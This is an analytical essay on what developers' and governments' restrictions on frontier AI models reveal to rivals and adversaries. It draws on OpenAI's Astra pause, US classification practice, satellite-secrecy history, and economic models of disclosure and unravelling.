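# What restrictions on frontier AI models reveal about their capabilities

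## What a restriction is and what it can reveal

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers sometimes withhold one, or let only certain people use it, because they think its abilities would do too much harm if misused. Governments have recently begun to impose such restrictions too. These restrictions are usually public, or soon become so, and competitors or hostile states can use them to infer what the model can do. A restriction may therefore draw attention to the dangerous ability it is meant to keep people from using. How much this matters depends on how much outsiders can actually infer and how much of that they already knew.

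On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra, and that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI said in the notice, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that the test results were from the previous few days and that it had reached its conclusion the night before. Under the Preparedness Framework, the safety policy OpenAI first published in December 2023, a model has "critical" cyber capabilities if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI did not explain how it had built a model that might do this.

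A rival that saw only that an expected model had not appeared, without the explanation, would have learned almost nothing, because companies hold back many models for ordinary reasons. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all spend months inside their companies before release, and in August 2025 OpenAI had a model with gold-medal skill at competition mathematics that the public would not see for months. A week after the Astra notice, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that appeared stronger than its best product. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release and that Model 2 was one of them. It did not cite danger as the reason.

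The Astra delay was informative because OpenAI had published a rule tying delays to test results. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). When a company has publicly promised to slow down if its tests reach a certain level, outsiders who see it slow down can infer that the tests reached that level. The inference is uncertain, since "cannot rule out" fits both a model well past the threshold and one whose tests were inconclusive. Rivals no longer had to infer the result after 1 September, when the company announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold and published results that included a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known flaws.

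In most real cases, the developer tells readers some things about a model and they infer others from the restriction. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) observes that readers learned about the model's performance partly from benchmark summaries that came with Anthropic's warning. It adds that it is impossible to tell from the public record whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

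Gating is any decision that limits who may use a model, when, or with which abilities switched on. A company can gate its own model, as OpenAI did, or a government can do it. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company ended up cutting off every customer. Differential access means giving chosen users, such as software defenders, a model or ability that others cannot have. OpenAI did this with Astra in September, when it reserved the model's advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. An adversary is a rival state, a rival developer or a criminal group that would act on knowledge of a model's capabilities. Rival developers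 may only be competing, but they read the same announcements and can act on them faster than most.

### Five things a rival might learn

A restriction can reveal that a capability exists, what field it lies in, how strong it is, and when and how the developer reached it. Some of these facts leak far more easily than others.

The Astra notice revealed both that a dangerous capability existed and what field it was in, since a company can hardly explain a delay on safety grounds without naming the danger. A restriction can also reveal the field without any explanation. If the first outsiders to receive a model are the makers of browsers and operating systems, an observer can guess that the model finds software flaws.

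A restriction reveals how strong a model is only if outsiders know what threshold the model met. OpenAI's threshold is public, so a rival could look up what "critical" means. Under a US executive order of June 2026, the government would preview "covered models" before anyone else sees them, but RUSI points out that the threshold for being "covered" is classified. A rival who learned that a model fell under the order would know that it had passed the threshold, but not what the threshold was.

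A developer that knows OpenAI saw these results in early August can compare them with its own test logs and estimate how far behind it is. It also learns something about OpenAI's pace, because OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". Anthropic disclosed similar information about Model 2, which it did not restrict as dangerous. It said the model was a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

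A restriction is least likely to reveal a developer's methods, which are often what a rival most wants to know. The greater risk is that details announced with the restriction will expose them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) raises this concern about models that companies use only in-house. Facts about model family or the allocation of computing power could expose a research strategy or alert competitors to a new training run well before release. The paper proposes giving model-family information to auditors and regulators first and to the public after a short delay.

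Existence disclosure is the common case in which outsiders learn that a capability exists but not how it works. It is often more harmful than it sounds.

### Why existence alone is worth knowing

A research group deciding whether to pursue a capability has to estimate its chance of success with present methods. Suppose it estimates one in ten, with a cost of 1 unit for trying and a payoff of 5 for succeeding. The expected return is 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5, so it does not try. Then it hears that a competitor has succeeded. It still should not be certain of success, because the competitor may have more computing power or better people. But if its estimate rises to one in two, the expected return becomes 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5, and the group goes ahead even though no code has leaked.

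The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogues ways that true information can do harm. It gives the nuclear bomb as an example, because merely showing that such a weapon is possible can make it more likely that someone else will build one.

OpenAI itself has acted on a signal of this sort. In September 2026 it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time. The effort began on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). According to the company's own account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, it set its AI agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others, and they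 resolved Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in total, roughly 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. If this account is right, rumours that someone had succeeded were enough to prompt a broad search that used a lot of computation.

It is disputed whether OpenAI heard only that others had made progress. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who with a colleague had unpublished work on the problem, says that OpenAI apparently already had a team on it. In Scientific American he alleges that after learning of the pair's work the company turned to "forcing", an often neglected version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. If he is right, the rumour gave OpenAI a direction to pursue as well as evidence that a solution was possible. The episode is also a poor natural experiment,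 because nobody had restricted access to anything and OpenAI gave a second reason for starting when it did, a step change in the performance of its internal model. Still, a leading developer redirected a large effort within days of hearing about someone else's progress, and a restriction might provoke the same response.

Drawing attention to a potent idea can increase risk even if the idea is already in print, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. There are countless ways to do damage and an adversary has to find the effective ones, so a defender who talks constantly about one of them narrows the search. In Bostrom's example, a concentrated public effort to defend against viral weapons may signal to an attacker that viruses are more promising than conventional explosives. Concealment can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it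 is valuable and put more work into it.

Bostrom was classifying these harms and did not try to establish how common or serious they are. For AI restrictions, the attention hazard must vary a lot by field. By August 2026, four months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, few adversaries could have needed Astra to think of using AI to break into software. A restriction that named a field nobody was watching would redirect far more effort.

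### Deep and shallow secrets

A rival can only search for what it suspects is there. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) distinguishes deep secrets, which outsiders do not know exist, from shallow secrets, which they know exist but whose content they lack. Existence disclosure turns a deep secret into a shallow one. Pozen takes the distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who gives the example of an employee whose boss holds a closed meeting about her performance. The secret is shallow if she knows about the meeting but not what went on there. If she has no idea that there was a meeting, the secret is deep, and she will never think to ask about it.

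Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. The secret of Astra became shallower in all four respects within a month. Knowledge spread beyond OpenAI's staff to the US administration, which the company voluntarily informed of its plans to delay the release, and to everyone who read the August notice. The test results followed in September.

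How deep a secret is also depends on which fact is taken to be the secret. Pozen notes that during the Second World War everyone expected the US government to be developing weapons, but hardly any outsiders could have anticipated a nuclear one. The atomic bomb programme was therefore a shallow secret when described as weapons development and a deep one when described as work on a nuclear weapon. The same is true of unreleased AI models. It is common knowledge that leading developers hold models stronger than their public ones, so this general fact is a shallow secret even before anyone restricts a model. But the fact that a particular model can break out of a hardened browser, as Astra did in expert-led tests, may be a deep secret until the developer acts on it.

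Deep secrecy helps guard against mosaic inference, in which adversaries combine harmless facts to work out a protected one, because it withholds those facts. Pozen grants this but points out that it also withholds them from citizens and allies, who might have used them to improve policy. He also thinks that deep secrets may be more prone to leaks, since a dissenting insider has few people to complain to, and that they come out dramatically, whereas shallow secrets tend to unravel slowly enough for their keepers to react. On the whole, he judges that deep state secrecy does more harm than good. His account of how secrets work applies to AI more easily than this judgment does, because governments owe their citizens an account of what they do, and it is less clear what a private company owes the public about an experimental model. A developer may also choose to keep a shallow secret, as OpenAI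 did in its August notice, which told the public what Astra might be able to do but not how the company had built it.

### Measuring the leak

A leak should be measured by the difference between what an adversary believes after seeing a restriction and what it would have believed anyway. An adversary that already thought it 90 per cent likely that some laboratory had a model like Astra learned little from OpenAI's notice, while one that had thought it 10 per cent likely learned a great deal.

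*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) uses the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where an attacker would have acquired the knowledge even if it had not been published. When a model is gated, an attacker has three main ways to acquire the knowledge.

- **Public models.** Anyone who had worked with GPT‑5.6 Sol could extrapolate to its successor.
- **Espionage.** In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models, as AI Frontiers recounts. A state intelligence service with similar access might know more than any announcement contains, and outsiders have no way of checking.
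- **The adversary's own research.** A developer with an equally strong model learns mainly that it has company.

The same notice can therefore reveal different amounts to different readers. Shevlane and Dafoe place those who benefit most from a publication in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it independently. This suggests that news of a restriction on a frontier model most helps a developer or state that is some months behind and has the computing power to catch up. A criminal group that cannot train such models has little use for the news that one exists, unless it can steal the model or get around the restriction.

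How much a restriction reveals also depends on when the information would otherwise have come out. OpenAI published Astra's test results 25 days after the August notice. If it would have published them then anyway, the notice mostly gave rivals a 25-day head start. If OpenAI had meant to keep Astra in-house permanently, the same notice would have revealed far more.

Researchers often defend a publication by saying that another group would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude that excuse from the decision and have researchers ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. That seems right for choosing a rule, but an estimate of what a particular restriction revealed should still account for what others were about to announce.

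Some observers are defenders, who must decide which systems to repair and how quickly. OpenAI named the safety and security communities among those it wanted to inform about Astra. Ding bases his analysis on the fact that a public warning reaches defenders and a competitor at once. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the programme that gave selected firms early use of Mythos Preview, starts from the premise that every disclosure which helps defenders also informs attackers. As with adversaries, what defenders learn from a warning depends on what they already know, and Shevlane and Dafoe note that an alarm is redundant if defenders already knew of the problem.

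The audiences are hard to separate because they want much the same facts. Details of a specific flaw can go privately to whoever maintains the software, as OpenAI was doing with two flaws that Astra had discovered. Defenders don't need to know how the company trained the model, but to judge how urgently to act, they need to know that the capability exists, what it targets, how strong it is and how recently it emerged. A rival deciding whether to speed up would want to know the same things.

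## How classification rules protect the fact that a secret exists

Governments had to decide how much to admit about secret capabilities long before AI developers did. In the United States, officials treat a capability's existence and its performance as separate pieces of information, and they can classify either without the other. A developer could use much of the same method to decide what to reveal about a restricted model, but it would lack most of the government's legal powers.

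The basic rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has been given the authority to classify.
- The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
- The information falls into a listed category, such as intelligence methods, scientific matters relating to national security, or the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems.
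- The official can identify or describe damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

The classification level depends on the damage that disclosure would be expected to cause. Information is Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". The same conditions apply to a programme's existence and its technical details. If admitting that a programme exists would do damage, an official can classify its existence, and an agency can then refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records on the subject.

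Two minor provisions address cases where protecting a secret could expose it. Classified documents must carry a short reason for their classification, but officials may leave the reason out if it would reveal more classified information. An agency may reclassify information it has already released only if it can recover the information "without bringing undue attention" to it. Similarly, an AI developer risks revealing sensitive information whenever it explains a restriction, and risks drawing attention to a public model or paper by withdrawing it.

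### Classification guides

Most people who mark documents as secret look up a decision that a senior official has already made and recorded in a classification guide for the subject. The Federation of American Scientists called these guides the system's "detailed operating instructions" and said more than two thousand were in use when President Obama signed the order.

The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) sets out what a guide must contain. A guide is mostly a table, in which each row gives one element of information, its classification level, the reason for classifying it and the date when the classification ends. Below each classified row is an explanation of why the information is valuable, what damage disclosure would do, and how staff may refer to the subject in unclassified settings, or "N/A" if there is no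 safe way to refer to it. The department does not release even its unclassified guides to the public, because a collected list of sensitive points may show an outsider what matters.

Before writing the table, officials must identify the source of the national advantage. The department lists the "fact of interest" by the government in an effort and the "fact of possession" as possible sources, separately from performance, lead time and surprise. Officials must also consider whether knowing of an achievement would lead a foreign nation to speed up its own work, and which details would be likely to do so. They are also supposed to ask whether a performance figure would do more good publicised as a show of force than kept secret. These are the right questions for an AI restriction too, but the manual offers no method for answering them beyond consulting technical and intelligence specialists.

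In 1955 the American government had declassified only its interest in controlled fusion reactors and the locations of the work, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946 to the Present* (2001). It declassified everything else about the programme in 1959.

### "Fact of" and "facts about"

The longest argument over whether to admit that a secret exists concerned spy satellites. President Kennedy made the whole reconnaissance programme secret early in his term, fearing that the Soviet Union would interfere with the satellites if the United States admitted to spying with them. By the 1970s interested members of the public knew about the satellites anyway, and officials had a reason to admit to them, since they needed to persuade Congress and voters that the United States could detect Soviet cheating on arms control treaties.

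The historian Jeffrey Richelson (2007), in *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance*, traces the dispute through government memos. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird recommended acknowledging the satellites in 1972, but Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, rejected the proposal. Two years later CIA director William Colby complained that officials who were asked about the satellites had to break security rules or look unresponsive. The Carter administration lowered the classification of the "fact of" satellite photography from Secret to Confidential in May 1978, and Carter acknowledged it in a speech that October. A State Department assessment later found that the bad consequences some officials had feared did not occur.

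The government had the same argument again over radar satellites. Analysts at the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs the satellites, judged in *Declassifying the "Fact of" NRO Radar Satellite Reconnaissance* (2006) that admitting that the satellites existed carried little risk. The press had speculated about them since the early 1980s, and several other countries were building their own. Secrecy was also doing harm, because officials could not evade questions "without looking foolish", and their evasions undermined the credibility of the whole classification system.

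Colleagues who disagreed expected that admitting the "fact of" the radar satellites would lead to releasing "facts about" them. They also thought that key adversaries underestimated the satellites and would give them more attention once the agency acknowledged them, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Richard Helms, a former head of the CIA, had earlier shared the worry that one disclosure would lead to others, according to the National Security Archive's history of the decision to declassify the NRO itself.

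The government acknowledged the radar satellites in June 2008. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Review and Redaction Guide* (2015), a manual for staff who review old documents for release, allows them to release the "fact of" radar reconnaissance but no "facts about" it. For photographic satellites, reviewers may disclose that pictures arrive in near-real-time but must delete the exact response times and the dates when satellites in still-classified programmes became operational. They may also remove harmless words around a deletion if a reader could use them to reconstruct what is missing.

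When reviewers do release a performance figure, they make it vague. They may give the best resolution of any imaging satellite only as "better than" 2 feet, which could mean 23 inches or 3 inches. The Department of Energy similarly releases the yields of nuclear tests as ranges, such as "20–150 kiloton". A rival learns that the capability exists and roughly how strong it is, but gets no precise figure to measure itself against.

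This record gives only limited support to the idea that admitting a secret exists is safe. The United States admitted it had both kinds of satellite after years of press coverage, when adversaries had little left to learn from an admission. The record is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a government or company admitted to a capability that nobody suspected.

### When harmless facts add up

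Separating facts does not protect a secret if an adversary can put them back together, so Section 1.7(e) of the executive order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items. They may do so only if the combination reveals an association or relationship that the items do not reveal individually and that meets the usual standards for classification. The Department of Defense tells its officials not to use this power merely because a lot of information is in one place.

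Under the department's rules, an ordinary commercial component cannot be classified unless someone has modified it to perform differently, even if a secret system depends on it. But the component's association with a particular programme can be classified. For example, anyone may know that a certain frequency-controlling chip exists, but the fact that a given project uses it may reveal what the project is for.

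In CIA v. Sims (1985), the Supreme Court accepted that a detail which looks trivial to a judge may be revealing to a foreign intelligence service that can combine it with other information, and that the head of the CIA was better placed to recognise such details. A freedom-of-information request had sought the names of institutions and researchers that worked on MKULTRA, the CIA's research programme on controlling human behaviour. The Court allowed the agency to withhold the researchers' names as intelligence sources, and names of institutions because an observer might use them to identify the researchers. The ruling rested on a statute protecting intelligence sources, not on the rules for compilations, but it became a leading authority for mosaic arguments generally.

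Pozen criticised how agencies used those arguments in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He accepted that mosaic inference is real but objected that the argument has no natural limit, because any fact might be the missing piece of some mosaic. People outside the agency also cannot refute the claim, because they do not know what the other pieces are. He wanted judges to examine such claims more closely, especially after agencies began to make them more aggressively following the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2003, for example, a federal appeals court let the Justice Department withhold the names of people detained in its investigation of the attacks, partly because a full list might show al-Qaeda how the investigation was proceeding.

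The government replies that judges lack the overview needed to spot a dangerous combination of information, and that explaining exactly how the pieces fit together would show an adversary what they reveal. The second point is a good reason not to explain in public, but a weaker reason to withhold the explanation from a judge, who can read a classified version in private.

AI developers could abuse the mosaic argument just as easily, because almost any fact about a model might help some rival. The executive order's test would limit this abuse by requiring a developer that wanted to withhold a harmless fact to name the other facts a rival would combine it with and the new conclusion that would follow. The threat of rivals combining harmless facts has probably grown, since AI makes it easier to search and combine public information. The defence department's manual now includes a question about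 whether a capability is "susceptible to data aggregation from artificial intelligence".

### Grades of admission

The government protects its most sensitive work with special access programmes, which limit information to fewer people than the classification level alone would. Under the executive order, officials may create one only if a statute requires it, or if the threat to the information is exceptional and the normal access rules are not enough. The Department of Defense grades these programmes by how much it admits about them.

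- **Acknowledged.** The department admits that the programme exists and may state its general purpose, but the details stay classified.
- **Unacknowledged.** The department protects the existence of the programme as well. Staff may need a cover story for where they work and what they buy.
- **Waived.** The programme is unacknowledged, and the Secretary of Defense has also waived the normal reports to Congress. Only the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee, and sometimes a few others, hear about it.

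Restrictions on AI models can be graded the same way. OpenAI's August notice about Astra was the equivalent of an acknowledged programme. A restriction would be unacknowledged if a developer found a dangerous capability, kept the model in-house and let outsiders assume it was held back for ordinary reasons, as many models are. In the equivalent of a waived programme, the developer would tell only a few named officials, leaving most of the government uninformed.

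Each step up the scale gives rivals less information but also leaves fewer people able to object if the developer is wrong. Moving down the scale is also much easier than moving up, because a developer can acknowledge a restriction later but can't make rivals forget one they already know about.

### A guide for one AI model

A classified review of an AI model is now plausible. In June 2026, the White House issued an executive order on covered models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its section on "secure frontier model deployment" gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing models' advanced cyber capabilities.

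Suppose an agency tests an unreleased model, M, on 3 March and finds that it can break out of hardened web browsers. A week later the developer postpones M's launch and lets twelve software companies use it to look for flaws in their products. The table shows how officials might write a classification guide for M, and how much of the information it protects would stay secret once people use the model.

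| Fact | Likely entry in the guide | What a customer or partner sees anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A review took place | Unclassified if such reviews are routine; otherwise Secret | Customers see the postponement; partners may be told the reason |
| Field of the capability | Secret; staff may say "national security testing" | Partners learn it from the work they are asked to do |
| Date of the test | Secret; staff may give the quarter | Customers can guess it to within weeks from the missed launch |
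| Test score | Secret; staff may say that M met the threshold, if that is public | Partners can run tests of their own and estimate it |
| Flaws that M found | Secret until repaired | The software's maker needs the details; everyone sees the repair |
| How the developer trained M | None, unless the government paid for or controls the work | Nothing directly |

The Department of Defense asks officials whether they can protect a piece of information, and for how long. By that standard, the field is the hardest entry in the table to protect, because the developer cannot give M to twelve companies without telling them what to do with it. The exact score is easier to protect because partners could only approximate it without knowing which tasks the agency had used, and a contract could forbid them to publish their own results. The training method is the easiest to protect, even though the guide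 does not cover it, because using a model reveals little about how someone built it.

The weak entries protect even less when a rival can combine public facts. A rival may know that the government tests leading models, that M's launch slipped in March, and that browser makers were among the first to use it. None of these facts is worth classifying alone, but together they suggest what the agency found and roughly when. Officials could classify a memo that combines the three, but they could not stop a rival from writing the same memo from news reports.

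A guide would therefore be most useful between the test and the first outside use of M. Until the launch is delayed, only government testers and the developer's staff know anything, and they could all use the same agreed wording. The unclassified statement for each row would help most, because a company that had already settled on "M is still in testing" would be less likely to improvise an explanation that named the danger.

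### Where the analogy fails

The executive order covers information that the government owns, controls or had someone produce. An agency could classify its own test result for M, but the developer could run a similar test and publish the score unless a contract or another law prevented it. Officials also may not classify information to restrain competition, so they could not classify the score just because a rival company would profit from it. The nearest precedent for broader control is the Atomic Energy Act. Its definition of "Restricted Data" covers all data on making atomic weapons, whether or not the government owns it, but is limited to atomic energy.

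Commercial pressure also makes secrecy harder. The NRO's users were largely government personnel, and the agency did not have to advertise its next satellite. A developer makes money by letting strangers use its models, and they can test those models as much as they like. If a launch is late, investors and customers who have planned around it will want to know why, and a company that sells shares to the public has legal duties to disclose material risks. Defence contractors handle this by reporting gains and losses on classified programmes without naming them. That works for a company with dozens of programmes, but if a developer has one flagship model, outsiders would know that an unexplained loss or delay concerned that model.

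AI developers are also less able than governments to deter their staff from leaking secrets. Before anyone sees classified information, the government must find them eligible, have them sign a nondisclosure agreement and establish that they need to know it. Unauthorised disclosure can lead to prison. Some employees of AI companies have clearances, but most do not, and many are foreign nationals or may later work for a rival. Developers can limit who knows about a test result and can sue over leaks, but the threat of a lawsuit is a much weaker deterrent than the threat of prison.

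However, a developer usually needs to keep its secret for a much shorter time. Under the executive order, officials who cannot set an earlier date for declassification classify information for 10 years, or up to 25 if it is sensitive enough. OpenAI published Astra's results within a month of its first notice. Protection too weak to keep a satellite programme secret might still last the few weeks that software makers need to fix their products.

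## What formal models predict an observer will infer

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a restriction should change an observer's beliefs. The observer takes the odds they gave a hypothesis beforehand and multiplies them by the chance of seeing the restriction if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

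Suppose one new frontier model in five has a dangerous capability, and developers restrict access to all of the dangerous models and no others. Before any announcement, an observer who knows this gives each new model a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. That chance rises to 100 per cent if the developer restricts the model and falls to zero if the developer releases it normally. The observer therefore learns whether each model is dangerous, including the four in five that nobody restricts.

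Information theory measures the leak in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the chance of a gate is 20 per cent, the observer's uncertainty about a model is −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8, or about 0.72 bits. The developer's decision removes all of that uncertainty, so it leaks an average of 0.72 bits per model. A gate conveys 2.32 bits and an ordinary release only 0.32.

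Now suppose developers gate every model. A gate is then equally likely whether or not the model is dangerous, so the ratio is one, the observer stays at 20 per cent and nothing leaks. Economists say that developers separate if only those with dangerous models gate them, and pool if they all do. (Gating a few harmless models as decoys would produce a leak somewhere in between.)

Pooling, in which developers gate harmless and dangerous models alike, is hard to sustain unless they can commit to a rule in advance. A developer with a harmless model loses customers by gating it, and would do better to prove that the model is harmless and release it. If every such developer does this, only the dangerous models remain gated, and the observer can again be certain that a gated model is dangerous.

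### How silence unravels

The same thing happens when developers choose what to publish. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains it with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples and know the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing, or something vague like "at least three", but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have made more money by saying so. By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six. Since buyers assume the worst about anything the seller doesn't disclose, the seller may as well state the true number.

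Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, sets out the process in rounds. His arithmetic carries over to AI if every developer has a safety score for its newest model, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and every developer wants outsiders to think its model is safe:

1. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume that each model has the average score, 50.
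2. Developers with scores above 50 gain by publishing, so they do. The silent ones now average 25.
3. Developers with scores above 25 publish, and the average among the silent falls to 12.5.
4. The average keeps halving until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish, and outsiders can infer that score from its silence.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved much the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot falsify them. In equilibrium, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything missing is unfavourable. The proof requires that the buyer can verify both the individual facts and the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A developer that runs 50 benchmarks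 and announces five is in a similar position, and a sceptical reader should assume that the other 45 results are no better than the worst of the five.

The unraveling argument also applies to restrictions. A developer that has held a model back for a reason unrelated to danger gains by giving that reason, as Anthropic did when it called Model 2 exploratory. If all such developers give their reasons, outsiders will read an unexplained restriction as a sign of danger. This works only to the extent that outsiders can check the explanations, since a developer with a dangerous model could also call it exploratory.

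Unravelling also depends on what the observer can do with the information. In Grossman's model, buyers pay a little more for each extra apple, so the seller always gains by proving there is one more. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies observers with only a few options, who often act the same way after a small change in belief. A rival deciding whether to speed up may be such an observer. If further evidence would not change the rival's pace, a developer gains nothing by disclosing it, so full disclosure need not follow.

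### When silence can be innocent

Unravelling is incomplete if a silent party might have nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, made this point about company managers, and Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed it. A manager who has no forecast cannot prove it, so a manager with a bad forecast can pretend to have none. Investors then value both companies somewhere between average and terrible.

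Golding calculated the score above which developers publish their safety test results, assuming that a quarter of tests are inconclusive and that a developer can always claim its own test was one of them. In equilibrium, developers with scores above 33 publish them and those with scores below 33 hide them. Half of the silent developers don't know their scores, which average 50, and the other half are hiding scores that average about 17. Outsiders can't tell the two groups apart, so they should estimate a silent developer's score at 33. A developer with exactly that score therefore does equally well by publishing or staying silent.

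In general, if the chance of having no usable result is p, developers hide scores below 100 × √p/(1 + √p).

| Chance that a developer has no usable result | Scores that developers hide | Share of silent developers who are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 41 | 29% |
| 25% | Below 33 | 50% |
| 4% | Below 17 | 80% |
| 1% | Below 9 | 90% |

Mandatory testing moves developers down this table. If the law requires a test before release, a developer can no longer claim that it never ran one, and its only remaining excuse for not publishing is that the test was inconclusive. More developers then publish, and outsiders draw a much worse conclusion about those that don't. A law could let developers keep their results confidential and still reveal a good deal about those results. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* similarly finds that firms withhold less as investors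 become more likely to know whether the firm has received information.

Industry custom can have the same effect as a law. Golding found that when testing is moderately expensive, a market can end up with either every firm testing or none. For example, an observer could infer little from a developer's silence about a biology test if no developer ran such tests, but a great deal if all of them did.

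Developers can respond to disclosure rules by changing what they learn. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) shows that firms investigate risks more when they can keep bad results private, so compulsory publication may leave everyone less informed. Requiring developers to test their models removes the option of not investigating, but still lets them choose how to test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) finds that sellers who design their own tests are likely to favour simple pass/fail ones. An AI developer that reports only whether its model crossed a threshold reveals less to rivals than one that publishes a score, but also less to everyone else.

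Outside news can also prompt disclosure. Jung and Kwon describe managers who withhold information until investors hear bad news from another source, then disclose it because it is less bad than what investors fear. Disclosing it reveals that they had been withholding it. A rumour about a dangerous model could put a developer in the same position.

Developers may also stay silent because publishing is costly. If publishing costs a developer as much as losing 10 points on the safety scale, developers with scores below 20 stay silent, even if outsiders know that every one of them has a result. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models both a lack of information and the expense of publishing as a disclosure cost that only the discloser knows. The cost is infinite for a firm with no information to disclose.

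The model explains why some companies volunteer bad news, as many do in the earnings forecasts that the paper analyses. Their disclosure costs are low, and investors would assume something worse if they said nothing. The model also shows that everyone may disclose despite the cost if terrible outcomes are common enough, because silence then looks so bad. This contradicts the common belief that any disclosure cost stops unravelling.

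Much of the harm an AI developer would suffer from publishing a test result comes from what rivals would learn. Outsiders can't observe that harm, so they can't easily tell whether a developer that withholds a result is hiding a danger or protecting a commercial secret.

### When a safety warning speeds up a rival

Ding's model of safety warnings has two laboratories, A and B. Laboratory A has tested an AI model and knows whether the tests produced proof of a dangerous capability and whether its own research has reached an advanced stage. Outsiders know neither. If A has proof, it can publish a warning or stay silent, but it cannot fake proof. Publishing also has a downside for A, such as the work of removing details that attackers could use, and only A knows how large that downside is. Defenders who hear the warning fix the affected software, which lowers the chance of an accident that would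 hurt the whole industry. Laboratory B also hears the warning, and either keeps to its planned pace or starts its next research push early.

The results depend on a few assumptions about the two laboratories:

- Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. A warning is therefore evidence of progress, even though it contains no benchmark scores.
- B gains more from speeding up if A is advanced, because B can still catch up and win part of the market.
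- Proof of the danger makes rushing more costly for B, which would also suffer in an accident.
- A loses more from B's pursuit if A is advanced.
- With no news at all, B would keep to its planned pace.

Once B has seen a warning, it speeds up only if it thinks the probability that A is advanced is at least u = (c + h − v_L)/(v_H − v_L). Here c is B's ordinary loss from speeding up, and h is the extra loss from risk once B knows the danger is real. B's gain from moving early is v_H if A is advanced and v_L if it isn't. In Ding's numerical example, c and h are both 3, v_H is 10 and v_L is 0, so u is 60 per cent.

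The main theorem compares u with q, the share of advanced laboratories among those with proof of danger. A warning speeds B up at least some of the time if q is higher than u, and never does otherwise. In the example, q is 70 per cent, which is above u, so warnings provoke pursuit.

If B sped up after every warning, advanced laboratories would keep quiet, because they have the most to lose from pursuit. Warnings would then come mainly from laboratories not worth chasing, so B speeds up only some of the time. In one version of the example, where a warning brings A a gross benefit of 4 units, 18 per cent of advanced laboratories with proof publish it, compared with 28 per cent of other laboratories with proof. B knows this, so a warning leaves it 60 per cent sure that A is advanced, rather than 70. At 60 per cent, B is indifferent between speeding up and not, and it speeds up after 61 per cent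 of warnings.

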